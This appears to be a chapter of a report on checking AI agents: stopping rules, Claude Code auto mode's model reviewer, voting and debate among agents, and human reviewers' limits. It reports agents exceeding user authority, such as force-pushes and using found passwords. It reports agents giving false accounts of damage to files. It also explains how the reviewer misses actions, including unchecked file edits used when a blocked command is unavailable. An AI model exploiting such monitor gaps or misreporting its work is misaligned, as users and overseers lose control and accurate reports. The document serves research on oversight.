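A reviewer can also score a run after every step, so that a team can stop a failing run early. Suppose the team stops any run whose score falls below a fixed level, and 5% of the steps in good runs score below that level by chance. If the steps are independent, about 64% of good 20-step runs will be stopped by mistake. The team needs a rule that limits the chance of a false alarm over the whole run.

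Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, provide one that works with any reviewer's scores. It has five steps:

1. The shop collects a few hundred finished runs with the reviewer's scores and the known results, and splits them into two groups.
2. On the first group, it fits a simple statistical model that estimates, from the scores up to step t, the probability g_t that the run will succeed.
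3. It converts that probability into a running ratio. If π is the share of runs that succeed, then M_t = (1 − g_t)/g_t × π/(1 − π). This estimates how many times more likely these scores are in a failing run than in a successful one.
4. On the second group, it takes only the successful runs and records the highest ratio that each reached. It sets the threshold near the top of this list, so that few successful runs would ever cross it.
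5. It calculates the ratio after every step of a new run and stops the run if the ratio crosses the threshold.

Suppose that 80% of the refund agent's runs succeed and that the threshold is 20. A run that goes wrong might look like this (the figures are an illustration):

| | Estimated chance of success | Running ratio |
|---|---:|---:|
| Before the first step | 80% | 1.0 |
| After step 1 | 85% | 0.7 |
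| After step 2 | 60% | 2.7 |
| After step 3 | 30% | 9.3 |
| After step 4 | 15% | 22.7 |

The shop stops the run after step 4.

The shop needs the second group of runs because it can only estimate the ratio. If the ratio were exact, its average across successful runs would be 1 at every step, and a theorem called Ville's inequality implies that it would reach 20 in at most 5% of those runs. The shop could then limit false alarms to a fraction α by setting the threshold at 1/α. When Sadhuka and colleagues tried a variant of this shortcut, it exceeded the false-alarm limit on two of three datasets.

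Their threshold allows for the estimation error. The shop chooses α, the largest acceptable false-alarm rate, and δ, the risk that an unlucky sample produces a threshold with a false-alarm rate above α. With n successful runs in the second group, (1 − α)^n must be no larger than δ. If both α and δ are 5%, the group needs at least 59 successful runs, by the same arithmetic as the rule of three. With fewer, the method sets an infinite threshold and never stops a run.

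The guarantee holds only if new runs resemble the earlier ones. The shop has to repeat the calibration after changing the agent, the reviewer or the kind of request, and it needs accurate records of which earlier runs succeeded. The guarantee doesn't cover how many failing runs the method catches. If the reviewer gives successful and failing runs similar scores, no threshold can separate them. For payments, the shop might prefer to limit missed failures, which it can do by swapping the roles of successful and failing runs in the calibration.

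On HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require several facts, Sadhuka and colleagues allowed a false-alarm rate of up to 40%. Their method caught 78% of failing runs, with a false-alarm rate of 31%. Stopping a run whenever the raw score fell below 0.4 caught 84%, but the false-alarm rate was 60%. A team using the method would want a limit much lower than 40% and would then catch fewer failures. On a set of mathematics problems, stopping runs early reduced token use by 16% but lowered accuracy from 57% to 49%. That isn't worthwhile unless computation is very expensive or a failing run can do damage before it ends.

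### Claude Code's permission check

Anthropic uses model review on a large scale in Claude Code, its coding agent. In auto mode, a second model allows or blocks actions that would otherwise need the user's approval. Auto mode became the default on several plans in August 2026, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists it as the starting mode on every plan from version 2.1.283.

Most actions never reach the reviewer. Claude Code automatically allows tools that can't change anything, such as file searches, and it allows edits to files inside the project because the user can inspect and undo them with version control. The reviewer handles the rest, including shell commands, web requests and edits to files outside the project.

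The reviewer, which Anthropic calls a classifier, reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that software removes the agent's explanations because they could talk the reviewer into a bad decision, and removes tool results because they can contain prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker has hidden in a file or web page. In Anthropic's tests, adding the explanations and results made the reviewer worse at stopping actions that went too far. When it saw only the tool calls, it missed fewer of these actions but blocked things the user had plainly requested.

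Because of this removal, if the agent cancels "job abc123", the reviewer can't tell whether the agent found that ID in a lookup or made it up.

The reviewer works in two stages. A fast filter answers yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it objects, the same model considers the action again and reasons before it decides. Anthropic published these error rates in March 2026:

| | False alarms, 10,000 ordinary actions | Misses, 52 overeager actions | Misses, 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data |
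|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

An overeager action is one that goes beyond what the user authorised, such as using a password the agent happened to find. The second stage reduces false alarms from 850 to 40 per 10,000 harmless actions, but it lets through some harmful actions that the filter had stopped.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) had not authorised a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code.

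After a block, the agent receives the reason and may look for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, control returns to the user. If the agent is running in an automated job with no user to ask, the program ends. This is safer than JevAct's rule, which lets a third version run unchecked, but an agent can still make several attempts at the same goal before anyone finds out.

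### Why one test found 17% misses and another 81%

An independent test gave a much worse result. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests for work on servers and software releases. Each request made the user's aim clear but left open which items the agent should change, how far the damage could spread or how much risk was acceptable. The agent took 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode missed 81.0% of those that exceeded the user's authority (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%).

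Part of the difference comes from file edits, which made up 36.8% of the actions and which the reviewer never checked. When the usual command for a job was unavailable, agents often edited the underlying file instead, which had the same effect. On tasks that involved cleaning up old files and data, auto mode missed 92.9% of the harmful actions. But the unchecked edits explain only about 11 of the 81 points, because the reviewer also missed 70.3% of the harmful actions it did check.

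The choice of cases probably matters more. Ji and colleagues built their requests around unclear permission, where Anthropic had already found most of its reviewer's mistakes. Anthropic's 52 cases came from real sessions in which an employee had refused the action or a later check had flagged it. The sample excludes harmful actions that nobody noticed, so it may contain too many obvious ones. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

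The false-alarm rates differ for a similar reason. Most of Anthropic's 10,000 actions were routine, whereas those in the independent test were close to the limit of what the user had allowed. The reviewer wrongly stopped 31.9% of the harmless actions it examined in the independent test.

Ji and colleagues attribute the gap to the different workload and don't claim to contradict Anthropic. Neither figure is the miss rate for everyday use, which is far below 81% for precise requests and probably above 17% for vague ones. Users can help by stating limits, because the reviewer checks their messages for authorisation. "Delete the local branches I merged before June" specifies what the agent may delete much more clearly than "clean up old branches".

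Anthropic has since changed the reviewer, according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Its input now includes whether a code repository is public and, before a command that could discard work, which changes the user hasn't saved to the project's history. The reviewer should now never approve some actions, such as sending secrets outside the company. In a test with artificial attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The miss rate was 11% for the plainly dangerous commands that Anthropic used to compare the reviewer with human testers. Anthropic did not report a new result on ambiguous requests, and it still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

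A command can also be exactly what the user asked for and still do something unexpected. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a user's request to deploy a project by running a program called "tool". Auto mode allowed the command, but the program also overwrote a source file, which neither the command nor the conversation revealed. The paper proposes running the command in a sandbox first and showing the reviewer a short report of what changed. With that report, the reviewer blocked the command, and the agent copied the files itself instead. The reviewer also blocked a database update that would have deleted three tables.

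This typically took about three seconds per approval, no longer than the same reviewer took without the report, and cost $0.019 per task instead of $0.017. The sandbox added another half second for each command that the reviewer allowed. The approach suits changes to files and databases, which software can copy. It is less useful for a refund or an email, because a sandbox can record the attempt but not what happens after the refund or email leaves the shop.

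## Voting and debate among several agents

A company can run several agents on the same task and use ordinary software to compare their answers, instead of having one model review another's answer. In a vote, the software selects the most common answer. In a debate, the agents read each other's answers and may revise their own before they vote. Either way, the company pays for several runs instead of one, and the benefit depends mostly on how often the agents make the same mistake.

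### Three votes on one refund

Three agents read the message about the cracked kettle, and each decides whether the shop should pay. Each agent is wrong 10% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. (The shop and its figures are still an illustration.) The majority is wrong if all three agents are wrong or if exactly two are, which can happen in three ways. If q is each agent's error rate, the majority's error rate is

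3q²(1 − q) + q³ = 3 × 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.001 = 2.8%

With five agents it would be 0.9%. The agents have to vote on a proposed payment, and the program then executes the winning call once, because three agents with access to the payment tool might pay three refunds.

Voting on an amount is safer than voting on yes or no, because two agents that are both wrong will often propose different amounts. The shop then gets a three-way split, which it can send to a person, instead of a wrong majority.

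On a two-way choice, voting helps only if each agent is right more than half the time. If each of three agents is wrong in 60% of cases of some kind, the majority is wrong in about 65% of them. Voting among repeated runs of one agent also can't correct a mistake the agent makes every time. Of the two agents that averaged 80%, the erratic one would rise to about 90% with three votes on a two-way choice. The steady one would stay at 80% because it would fail on the same gift-card orders in all three runs.

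### Errors that agents share

A simple model shows how much shared errors cost. With probability r, all three agents share one draw, so they are all right or all wrong together. Otherwise they decide independently. The majority's error rate is then

r × q + (1 − r) × (3q²(1 − q) + q³)

At r = 0.5 this comes to 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 2.8%, or 6.4%. Half of the benefit of voting has gone.

In this model, r is also the correlation between any two agents' errors. It determines how many independent voters the group is worth. If v is the variance of one vote, the average of N votes has a variance of v(1 + (N − 1)r)/N. The average of M independent votes has a variance of v/M. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of voters:

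M = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

| r | Error, 3 agents | Effective voters, 3 agents | Error, 5 agents | Effective voters, 5 agents |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 2.8% | 3.0 | 0.9% | 5.0 |
| 0.2 | 4.2% | 2.1 | 2.7% | 2.8 |
| 0.5 | 6.4% | 1.5 | 5.4% | 1.7 |
| 0.8 | 8.6% | 1.2 | 8.2% | 1.2 |

However many agents the shop adds, the effective number never exceeds 1/r and the error rate never falls below r × q. Three agents with a correlation of 0.2 do better than five with a correlation of 0.5. The table is a rough guide, because real errors don't follow this all-or-nothing pattern. Some requests are merely harder than others for every agent.

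Shared errors do the most damage when the shop treats agreement as proof, for example by paying automatically whenever all three agents agree and sending every split to a person. If the agents are independent, about one unanimous decision in 730 is wrong. At r = 0.5, about one in 17 is wrong. The shop could not tell from an individual decision whether its agents were correlated, and correlated agents would look better because they would send only half as many cases to staff.

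### How much different models overlap

Mixing models from different companies may reduce r less than expected, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), by Kim, Garg and colleagues, measured this overlap using more than 350 models. One dataset held the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on Helm, a leaderboard run by Stanford. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on average, while random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. Among 349 models on a larger leaderboard, run by the company Hugging Face, the figure was 42%, against 13% by chance, on questions that mostly had ten options.

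Models from the same company overlapped more in their wrong answers on both leaderboards. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. On Helm, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

These percentages measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, so they are not values of r, which depends on how often both are wrong at once. On a yes-or-no question, for example, two wrong models always agree, whatever the value of r. Mistakes in the answer key could also explain part of the overlap, because models that all found the true answer would be counted as making the same error. This would affect accurate models most. The study predates today's leading models, but its finding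 about accuracy gives little reason to expect newer models to differ more from each other.

Overlapping errors also affect models used as reviewers. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for the others, the key generally overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked shared mistakes as correct. A team that wants a second or third model should count the errors the models share on its own test tasks before it pays for another.

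### A vote at every step

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right has practically no chance of completing a million steps without an error. Voting on finished attempts wouldn't help, because almost none would be correct. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) therefore took a vote at every step.

The test was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle where the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. Twenty disks take 2^20 − 1 moves, or 1,048,575. For each move, the software made fresh calls to GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length. Each call contained the general strategy, the position of the disks and the previous move, and the model returned the next move and the resulting position. The software collected answers until one had k more votes than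 any other, then passed the winning position to the next step.

The error formula for this rule assumes that each vote is right with probability p and that only one wrong answer competes. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead, and swap right and wrong throughout. The mirrored sequence ends with the wrong answer k ahead. It has k fewer right votes and k more wrong ones, so it is less likely by a factor of ((1 − p)/p)^k. The same factor applies to every such pair of sequences, which gives

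probability that the right answer wins = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

For the refund agents, with p = 90% and k = 3, the error rate is 0.14%, and a decision takes 3.7 votes on average. A fixed panel of five would be wrong six times as often. The rule is more efficient because it adds votes only when the agents disagree.

For a task with s steps, the chance of no error at all is that probability raised to the power s. For the 1,048,575 moves of the puzzle, it works out as follows:

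| Accuracy of one vote | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 99% | practically 0 | 34% | 98.9% |
| 99.9% | 35% | 99.9% | over 99.99% |

The vote lead needed to accept an answer grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so very long tasks need few extra votes per step. Meyerson and colleagues estimated the model's accuracy on a sample of moves, chose a lead of three votes (k = 3), and then solved the whole puzzle without a wrong move.

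The method has requirements that an ordinary task may not meet. Someone has to know how to divide the task into small steps. The right answer has to be the most likely one at every step, because otherwise extra votes make failure more certain. Here the prompt contained the strategy, so the model only had to follow it. Software also has to recognise when two answers are the same, which is easy for a move in a puzzle and hard for a paragraph of text.

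The errors must also be independent, and these were not entirely independent. If they had been, the first two votes should both have been wrong at no more than one or two of the million steps. This happened considerably more often when the software accepted long answers and repaired badly formatted ones. Discarding such answers reduced these double errors, apparently because a long or malformed answer is a sign that the model's reasoning has gone wrong. Even so, one step took 18 rounds of voting to settle.

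Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short program can also solve the puzzle. Stepwise voting should be more useful for long jobs whose steps are simple but require reading, such as copying amounts from thousands of invoices. It would not catch an error that every agent makes, such as misreading a refund policy in the same way.

### How a debate works

In the usual form of debate, the agents go through these rounds:

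1. Each agent answers the question alone and gives its reasons.
2. Each agent receives the question again, along with its own answer and the other agents' answers and reasons. All of them then answer a second time.
3. The agents repeat this for a fixed number of rounds, usually between two and five.
4. Software takes a majority vote on the final answers.

If two agents think the kettle arrived cracked and a third thinks the customer changed her mind, the third may notice a phrase it had overlooked and switch. The other two may instead switch to its view, rightly or wrongly. In some versions of debate, each agent sees only some of the others' answers, or a central agent reads them all and writes the revised answer.

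Since a debate ends in a vote, it can appear to work even if the discussion contributes nothing. To separate the two effects, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, also counted how the five agents voted before reading each other's answers. They tried nine versions of debate on seven tests. The table compares this initial vote with the debate version that had the highest average score. Much of the difference came from the simple arithmetic test, so the table also gives averages for the other six, calculated from the published scores.

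| | One agent | Best version of debate | Vote without debate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-7B, all seven tests | 72.1% | 73.8% | 76.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, without arithmetic | 70.5% | 73.4% | 73.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, all seven tests | 62.0% | 69.9% | 72.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, without arithmetic | 60.2% | 67.4% | 69.7% |

On the arithmetic test, Qwen agents scored 81% alone, 99% by voting and 67% in one version of debate. Debate did better than voting on some other tests, including medicine and common-sense questions answered by Qwen agents. Overall, voting was at least as accurate as debate and took much less computation.

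Choi and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why debate need not help. In their model, an agent attaches a weight to each possible answer and picks an answer with a probability proportional to its weight. After each round it adds one unit to an answer's weight for every agent that gave that answer. Consider an agent with a total weight of W, a share p of which is on the right answer. It reads n answers, each of which is right with the same probability p. Its expected share afterwards is

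(pW + pn) / (W + n) = p

Expected accuracy therefore stays the same, however long the debate lasts. (Mathematicians call such a process a martingale.) A particular debate can still move the agents towards or away from the truth, but these movements cancel out on average.

In this model, debate can remove the benefit of voting. If three independent agents are each right 70% of the time, an immediate majority vote is right 78% of the time. If they first debate until they all agree, the vote returns their shared answer, which is still right only 70% of the time.

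The result depends on the assumption that agents count answers without judging the arguments for them. If good arguments persuade more often than bad ones, debate raises accuracy. Choi and colleagues imitated this by making each agent keep the right answer once it found it, and accuracy rose above 80%. That method needs the answer key, but a code check can sometimes take its place. If software can confirm that one agent's proposed amount matches the order, the program shouldn't let the other agents persuade it to change that amount.

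### Agreement after a debate

*Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) measures how discussion affects agents' independence. Three copies of one model debated for three rounds. In a control condition called reflection, the agents reconsidered their answers for the same number of rounds without seeing the others' answers, so any difference between the conditions came from the exchange rather than from extra computation. The results below are in percentage points and cover multiple-choice questions with a known answer.

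| | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Accuracy: debate compared with the first vote | +1.2 | +0.5 (inconclusive) | +1.2 |
| Unanimous wrong answers: debate compared with reflection | +3.1 | +7.4 | +3.6 |

Debate makes agreement of every kind more common, so the second row doesn't prove on its own that a unanimous answer is less trustworthy after a debate. The effective number of voters is better evidence. Batra and colleagues calculated it with the formula above, using questions on which the agents initially disagreed. After twelve rounds of debate, three agents were equivalent to between 1.02 and 1.07 independent voters, compared with between 1.70 and 2.10 after twelve rounds of reflection.

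When a debate began with a two-to-one split and ended in agreement, the original majority won 73% to 83% of the time. Agents that defer to the majority keep most of the benefit of the first vote, which may explain why debate did slightly better here than expected under the martingale model. They also keep the first vote's mistakes, and once they all agree, there is no dissenting vote to show that the answer might be wrong.

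Agents often changed their answers before reasoning about them. The researchers interrupted Qwen agents right after they read the other answers and made them choose. Of the answers that agents eventually changed during debate, 65% had already changed at that point, compared with 22% in reflection. So the explanation an agent writes for its new answer is weak evidence of why it switched.

All three models are small, with about 8 to 10 billion parameters, and larger models may be better at resisting a wrong majority. Until someone shows that they are, a team that sends disagreements to a person should count the votes before the agents talk to each other.

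### Where debate has helped

Debate has produced large gains on problems where agents can test an argument. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, Wu, Li and Li (2025) used logic puzzles in which some characters always tell the truth, some always lie and others may do either. The agents debated one character at a time to work out each one's type. Debate raised the share of puzzles solved from 17% in the first vote to 69% with four characters, and from 3% to 36% with eight.

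These puzzles suit debate unusually well. Each agent solved only 23% to 35% of them at first, so the first vote had few correct answers to draw on. A proposed solution is also much easier to check against the characters' statements than to find, which gives correct arguments an advantage. But the debate used far more computation than the first vote, and a stronger model such as GPT-5 could settle ties, so the exchange of arguments may not explain the whole gain.

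Even here, agents seldom overturned a wrong majority. The two models best at this reached the right answer in 34% and 30% of such cases, and the weakest in under 4%. Wu and colleagues found that these rare reversals contributed more to final accuracy than any other change of answer, so the quality of the models matters more than the number of rounds. A second pass through the characters made no significant difference.

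*MADIAVE* (Huang and Caragea, 2025) reports smaller gains on an online retail task in which models deduce a product's features, such as heel height, from its photo and title. Two copies of GPT-4o improved by 0.2 to 3 points, depending on the type of product, in the first one or two rounds of debate. After that, scores fluctuated without improving further, and the agents often agreed on a wrong answer. These gains are relative to a single model, and a vote can often match them. A team that wants to try debate should therefore compare it with a vote that uses the same amount of computation, and stop after two rounds.

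### Pooled agents and coordinated teams

Agents can also divide a job among themselves, but then one agent's mistakes can end up in the others' work. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study by Google and MIT, compared a single agent with four kinds of team, all with the same tools, instructions and computing budget. It tested up to nine models on six sets of tasks, including financial analysis, web research and programming.

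| Structure | How it works | Average success | Error amplification |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Single agent | One agent does everything | 46.6% | 1.0 |
| Pooled agents | Each works alone, and software joins their outputs | 37.0% | 17.2 |
| Debating agents | All exchange messages and seek agreement | 47.7% | 7.8 |
| Coordinated team | A coordinator assigns work and cross-checks the results | 46.3% | 4.4 |
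| Mixed team | A coordinator, plus direct messages between agents | 45.2% | 5.1 |

The last column estimates, from the tokens in each run's record, how much extra work coordination failures caused. It doesn't mean that pooled agents gave 17 times as many wrong answers, which would be impossible because the single agent already failed on more than half of the tasks. A simpler measure is the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's. Based on the table's averages, this ratio is about 1.2 for pooled agents and 1.0 for a coordinated team. The token-based estimate also did not significantly predict a team's success once the researchers had accounted for the team's other properties.

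Cross-checking reduced some kinds of error. Kim and colleagues at Google found that results left out necessary information in 24.1% of cases with pooled agents and in 8.3% with a coordinator. Contradictions fell from 16.8% to 9.1%. The software joined the pooled agents' outputs without comparing them or holding a vote, so their poor results are evidence against unchecked pooling, not against voting.

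Whether a coordinated team beat a single agent depended on the task. In financial analysis, success rose from 34.9% with a single agent to 63.1% with a team, because one agent could read company filings while others studied the news and the firm's operations. In a planning task based on the game Minecraft, success fell from 56.8% to 28.2%. Each step depended on the one before, and the agents used their budget to tell each other things that a single agent could look up in one step.

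The study's most robust finding is that extra agents rarely help when a single agent already succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. The 45% threshold comes from only six sets of tasks, two of which had 20 tasks each, and from models that are now about a year old or more. Even so, the refund agent works through a short chain of dependent steps and should succeed far more often than 45%, so dividing its job among several agents is unlikely to make it more reliable.

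## How often human reviewers catch errors

The shop sends a refund to a person when three agents disagree about it or a code check stops it. The delay is worthwhile only if people catch a good share of the errors in the cases they review. In a large test that Anthropic published in August 2026, human reviewers caught about one in seven errors.

### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, where they approved or rejected an agent's actions at permission prompts. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

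Anthropic then compared their decisions with those of auto mode, the model reviewer in Claude Code, on the same commands. It published the totals and the figures for the two kinds of disagreement, so readers can calculate the remaining figures by subtraction.

| | Tester rejected it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Auto mode blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
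| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers' catch rate was 13.6%, compared with 89% for auto mode. Claude Code's real users reject only 3% of prompts, so the testers did better than they would have by rejecting prompts blindly at that rate, but not by much.

Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session rejected it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already seen 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's catch rate stayed flat. Fatigue could explain the testers' decline, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. If careless testers clicked through more prompts, their carelessness would account for some of the decline. Fatigue also can't be the main problem, because about 83% of testers missed the command even early in a session.

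Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these results to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The testers weren't risking their own files, and a developer who could lose a month's work might read more carefully. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers rejected harmless prompts.

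These limits make 13.6% a poor estimate for any particular team, but they probably don't reverse the result. Even if developers working on their own projects caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still miss most.

The result applies to commands that are obviously dangerous. People might compare better with auto mode on vague requests, where auto mode did much worse in the test by Ji and colleagues. Whether "clean up old branches" covers a particular branch depends on what the user meant, which the user knows and a model has to infer.

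### Serious harm in real sessions

Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

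This comparison is weaker than the experiment. Users chose their own mode, so those who approved by hand may have been doing riskier work. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. If the safety systems flagged auto mode sessions more than about 2.6 times as often (6.3 divided by 2.4), serious harm would be more common in auto mode overall. Anthropic doesn't give the flagging rates, so the figures can't establish its conclusion, though they are consistent with it.

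### Rare errors and repeated requests

People are bad at watching for rare events. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises research on human monitoring, in which people miss a larger share of signals as the signals become rarer and the sessions get longer.

Part of this decline can be a reasonable response to the odds. Signal detection theory, a standard account of such decisions, separates a reviewer's ability to tell wrong from right from the amount of evidence she wants before she objects. Suppose that a share π of refunds is wrong, that a needless objection costs F, and that a missed error costs M. Objecting is then worthwhile only if the evidence is more likely to appear with a wrong refund than with a right one, by a factor of at least

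(1 − π)/π × F/M

If one refund in 200 is wrong, and a missed error costs the same as a needless objection, the reviewer should object only when the evidence is at least 199 times as likely for a wrong refund as for a correct one. The reviewer should therefore approve almost everything. If a missed error costs 50 times as much as a needless objection, the factor drops to about 4.

A needless objection interrupts the reviewer's own work at once, while the loss from a wrong refund falls on the shop, perhaps weeks later. Even when she is fully alert, she may therefore require far more evidence of an error before objecting than the shop would like. As the agent improves, π falls and she requires still more evidence.

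Approval fatigue makes this worse. The term refers to the decline in a reviewer's attention as approval requests accumulate. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a guard that sends a reviewer five actions a day with one that sends five hundred, and argues that the second can be the less safe of the two. Suppose that 5 of an agent's 500 daily actions are dangerous. A reviewer who sees all 500 and catches 10% of the dangerous ones stops one every two days. If software instead picks out 20 suspicious actions, including 4 of the dangerous ones, and the reviewer catches half of those, she stops two a day. (The figures are an illustration, and the gain depends on the software picking well.)

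Many Claude Code users respond to the number of approval prompts by avoiding them. About half of the active users of the command-line version had written rules that approve certain shell commands in advance, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off. Users approve 97% of the prompts they see, according to Anthropic, but this is weaker evidence because most commands are harmless, so approving them may often be correct.

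*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users approved actions automatically more often than others did, but also interrupted the agent more often. They may have moved from approving each step to watching for trouble, rather than giving up on review. We can't tell from usage counts whether they catch more errors that way.

### Prompts that hide the effect

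A careful reviewer can still miss an error because the approval prompt doesn't show it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which runs a project's set-up program. The command looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the program contains. In another example, a user asks Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to replace one word in a file. The approval prompt shows a chain of shell commands, with an option to stop being asked about the one that makes the change.

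Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing their access to files. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness without demonstrated harm. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, then had an agent label all 290 and reviewed its work.

They count user review as a contributing cause in 105 reports. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (a few reports had both problems). These counts don't show how often reviewers catch errors. A user who rejects a bad deletion has little reason to report it, so successful reviews are missing from the sample, and most of the 105 reports concern people who weren't reviewing at all.

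The agent's own account is a poor substitute for a clear prompt. In reports of harm or attacks that recorded the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% of cases and gave a false account in another 11%. A user who relies on the agent's summary has no independent way to know what happened to her files. Of the cases where the researchers could tell, 40% involved a loss that the user couldn't fully undo.

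In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a controlled study, 36 people did programming tasks with an agent whose output was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes silently defective. Participants were often highly confident while missing the silent defects. Some ran generic checks that didn't reveal the defect, and others had evidence of it but misread it.

Showing reviewers more information doesn't necessarily help them catch errors. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, found that people missed small but important errors when they reviewed a long display of the agent's steps. A new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. Reviewers' confidence therefore isn't a reliable measure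 of how well a review process works.

### Wrong advice and trained doctors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent scrutiny. It can affect even attentive people who are motivated to get the answer right.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. A supposed AI system suggested a rating for each. Its first ten suggestions were correct, to build the radiologists' trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

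| Radiologist's experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Because 30% of the later suggestions were wrong, the rarity of errors can't explain these results. The suggestions themselves misled the readers. The three groups also performed almost identically when the suggestions were correct, so a hospital that saw only those cases could not tell which of its radiologists could catch an error.

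Training in the use of AI doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, run between June and August 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. One group got the advice unchanged, while the other got advice in which the researchers had inserted errors on three cases. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician.

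Three physicians who didn't know which group a participant belonged to scored the answers. Scores averaged 84.9% in the group given correct advice and 73.3% in the group given the set containing errors, an adjusted difference of 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Participants' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

These averages include the three cases in which both groups got correct advice. If those cases were unaffected, the loss on the other three was about 28 points, twice the average. But the trial had no group without AI advice, so part of the gap may come from lacking good advice rather than from following bad advice. The trial was also small and is reported in a preprint.

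*AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, from AuntMinnieEurope, describes an older study that compared clinicians' diagnoses with and without AI. Jabbour and colleagues surveyed clinicians from hospitals in 13 American states in 2022 and early 2023. McKnight's Senior Living reports that the clinicians got 73.0% of diagnoses right on their own. Seeing a standard AI model's predictions raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, while seeing a deliberately biased model's predictions lowered it by 11.3 points. Adding explanations to the biased model's predictions recovered only 2.3 points, which was not statistically significant.

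### Signed filings with invented cases

A lawyer who signs a court filing vouches for it, and checking that a cited case exists takes minutes. Even so, Damien Charlotin's database of court decisions about AI fabrications listed 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, according to Vaquill, a legal-technology vendor. Of those cases, 1,492 were American, up from 1,058 in early June. Ott (2026), in *3 Strategies To Reduce AI Sycophancy In Legal Work*, also puts the total above 2,000.

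Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material, so it records only failures that somebody noticed. The count may be rising because more people use AI, courts look harder, or more readers send Charlotin examples.

In a Californian custody dispute over a Labrador called Kyra, one lawyer cited two invented cases. The opposing firm didn't catch them and repeated them in its own papers, including a draft order that a judge then signed. Eugene Volokh, a law professor at UCLA, told the Los Angeles Times that thousands of fabrications may have escaped notice, though that is a guess (*How a custody fight over an old dog*, 2026).

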